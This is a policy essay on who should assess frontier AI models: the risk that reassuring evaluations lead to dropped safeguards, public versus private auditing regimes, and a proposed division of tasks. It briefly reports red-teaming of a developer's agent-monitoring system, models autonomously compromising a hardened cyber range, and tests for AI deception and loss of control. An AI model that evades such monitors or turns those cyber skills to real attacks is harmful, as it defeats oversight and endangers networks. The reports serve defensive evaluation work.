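A pass cuts the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 9%. But if Larkfield removes the filter because of the pass, the expected damage is twice what it would have been without any test. The test would have to catch more than 80% of dangerous models before removing the filter made sense, and an assessor with a week of AL1 access cannot show that it does.

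A reassuring assessment can also make other people less careful. A hospital may stop checking the model's output, and a legislator may decide that a new law is unnecessary. In one sentence, METR's review of the August risk report agrees that the risk was low but adds that the company may have crossed its warning threshold. A press officer could accurately quote the first half of that sentence and mislead readers by leaving out the second.

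This danger grows with the number of reports, so a fund that pays for many of them should care about how assessors write them. A report that finds nothing should state how often the test would probably miss a dangerous model, what the assessor could not see and how long it had. The sponsor could also make developers agree not to cite a pass as grounds for removing a safeguard unless the assessor had tested the model without that safeguard. An assessor that can't estimate even roughly its chance of missing the danger should not offer a pass. At present, that rules out most reassuring verdicts on deception.

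### When public bodies audit

Other industries have had to decide which checks to leave to private firms. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine auditing regimes, nearly all American, including those for certifying civil aircraft, approving medical software, checking cyber security at nuclear power plants and auditing the annual accounts of public companies.

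The study divides an audit into three steps: designing the audit, collecting the evidence, and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For devices that use radio frequencies, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only supervises the auditors.

Public bodies tended to be more involved when the information was sensitive, the company's claims were costly to check, the risks were very uncertain, and outsiders could be severely harmed. Stein and colleagues call this combination "criticality". Public bodies also did more where a few companies dominated the industry. Where criticality was low, efficiency mattered more, and the work tended to go to whoever already had the staff and skills.

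Frontier AI meets all these conditions, though some parts of an audit meet them more than others. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. They think private firms under public oversight could more efficiently run black-box tests and audit a developer's security and management.

The study describes who audits each industry but does not measure whether the audits work. It assumes that a regime is likely to be effective if the auditor's characteristics suit the risks, which is plausible but incomplete. Aviation is its example of close public involvement, but Hadfield and Clark cite the underfunded regulator of the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. A government that copied aviation's division of labour without adequately funding its regulator could repeat that failure.

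### Who should write the tests

Thurnherr and colleagues ask more narrowly who should develop each evaluation. Developing an evaluation can require different skills and access from running it. For example, a biologist can write questions about laboratory methods without access to the model being tested.

Thurnherr and colleagues propose a decision in two stages. The first rules out anyone who lacks the expertise, money, model access or security clearance needed to do the work. The second compares the remaining candidates on speed, suitable independence, and whether a public body could tell if the finished test was bad. Speed matters most where a serious harm could happen soon and no good test exists.

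They apply this to three examples:

- **Detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, with deep access to the model.** The developers of this test may need classified information, and a leak could be disastrous. A public body should do it in-house.
- **Help for novices who want to make a biological weapon from published information.** A suitable test compares how people manage a relevant task with and without the model. It needs specialists but probably no secrets, so public bodies should fund several outside groups and perhaps require developers to produce tests of their own.
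- **Help with cyberattacks, tested through an interface.** Expertise exists both inside and outside government, and most of the information is unclassified. The recommendation is the same as for the novices.

The two biological examples show that a safety question's subject alone does not determine whether private assessors can answer it. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating the need for security clearances, since much useful work on biological risk can test harmless skills, such as whether a model can explain why an ordinary experiment failed.

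These criteria adapt the framework of Stein and colleagues, and Merlin Stein and Robert Trager worked on both papers, so the papers' agreement should count as one argument instead of two. But private assessors' recent work fits the recommendation on security. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI that it ran with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. A company can easily confirm such weaknesses.

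### What a public laboratory can do

UK AISI has shown that a government body can test the most capable models. In December 2026, it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. The institute had hardened this one and had not planted a way in, so a model had to discover real weaknesses to solve it.

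Both of OpenAI's models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so almost any criminal who could obtain the model without its safeguards could afford such an attack. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until another company's model did so in April.

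The institute tested the models with their safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot do. But the simulation had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access than intended at the start. The result is strong evidence that the models can do original security research, but weaker evidence of how they would perform against a bank whose staff were watching for attacks.

It also goes somewhat against the advice to leave cyber tests to outsiders. A private firm with the right specialists could presumably build a similar network, and might do it sooner. But a public laboratory can keep a network secret, reuse it on every developer's models and publish an alarming result without losing a client. It can also lend the network to approved private assessors, so that each doesn't have to pay to build its own.

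A public laboratory does not need permission to test models that anyone can download. In 2025, CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less secure than American ones. For unreleased models, UK AISI and CAISI depend on developers' cooperation much as METR does. Executive Order 14409 did not change this, because its vetting is voluntary. A public body gets better access than a private assessor only when a law lets it demand what it needs.

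### Why governments cannot do it all

The first difficulty for a public body is staffing. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for auditing, as it does for nuclear safety and medicines, though they call the figure a rough approximation. At $300,000 a specialist, 200 people would cost $60 million a year. That is affordable, but Brundage and colleagues put the whole profession at only a few hundred people. A government that hired 200 of them would be taking staff from the private assessors whose numbers an AMC was supposed to increase, and would be paying through both salaries and the AMC to address the same shortage.

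Government pay scales make it harder for a public body to hire specialists. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, can set its own salaries. It raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, enough to employ about 120 specialists for two years at roughly $300,000 a year each. AI developers can pay far more than METR or a government agency. An agency may attract people who want to serve the public or work with secret information, but it will lose some of them after a few years.

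Politics can change what a public body looks for. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute, CAISI, dropped "safety" from its name the same year. The commerce secretary presented CAISI's findings on DeepSeek as proof of American superiority, which gives foreign readers a reason to doubt them even if they are correct. Governments have a legitimate say over priorities, but an assessor that examines whatever the current minister cares about will leave gaps. Thurnherr and colleagues also warn that a public institute could become a "single point of failure" if its budget fell.

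An agency can hire contractors for skills it lacks. This works well for a specific job, such as writing questions about viruses, and government experts can add the classified parts. But coordination takes time, and a contractor may also work for the developers whose models the agency is testing. The government's report then has the same conflict of interest as a private one, and readers are less likely to look for it there. If the agency no longer employs anybody who can judge the contractor's work, then, like a hospital, it is buying a credence good whose quality it can't verify.

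One American proposal would use a federally funded research and development centre as the assessor. These centres do long-term research for a government agency, and each is a private organisation, such as a non-profit or university, or a unit of one. MITRE and RAND run several, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, is also one. They can usually pay more than the civil service and handle classified material, and federal rules require them to avoid conflicts of interest.

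The rules also generally bar these centres from competing with private firms for federal contracts. One would therefore be a good choice for re-checking private audits because, like the engineering colleges in Gujarat, it would have no prospect of winning the first auditor's clients. It would still depend on its sponsoring agency for money and on developers or Congress for access. Expanding an existing centre's work would probably be quicker than founding a new centre, but few existing ones have much experience with frontier models, so the centre would have to recruit from the same few hundred people.

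### A division of tasks

The following division assumes that a law or contract gives the assessors the access they need. "Private" means private work under public oversight.

| Task | Who should do it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a developer follows its own safety policy | Private | An inspector can review the same records later |
| Test a developer's defences against intruders and thieves | Private | The skills exist, and the company can confirm each flaw |
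| Test through an interface for abilities that involve no state secrets | Private | Several teams can try different methods |
| Study whether a model helps novices in biology, using published information | Private, with public grants | It needs specialists more than secrets |
| Build and run the most demanding simulated networks | Joint | A public body can own a network that many assessors use |
| Develop tests for deception and loss of control | Joint | Researchers need freedom to experiment, and a public body can repeat the tests with white-box access |
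| Measure how far AI is speeding up a developer's research | Joint | A private team can investigate while officials read the evidence that the public can't see |
| Test for help with weapons where the answers are classified | Public | A leak could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent |
| Approve assessors and arrange re-checks of their work | Public | Assessors should not supervise their competitors |
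| Decide how much risk is acceptable | Public | The people who bear the risk can vote out a government |
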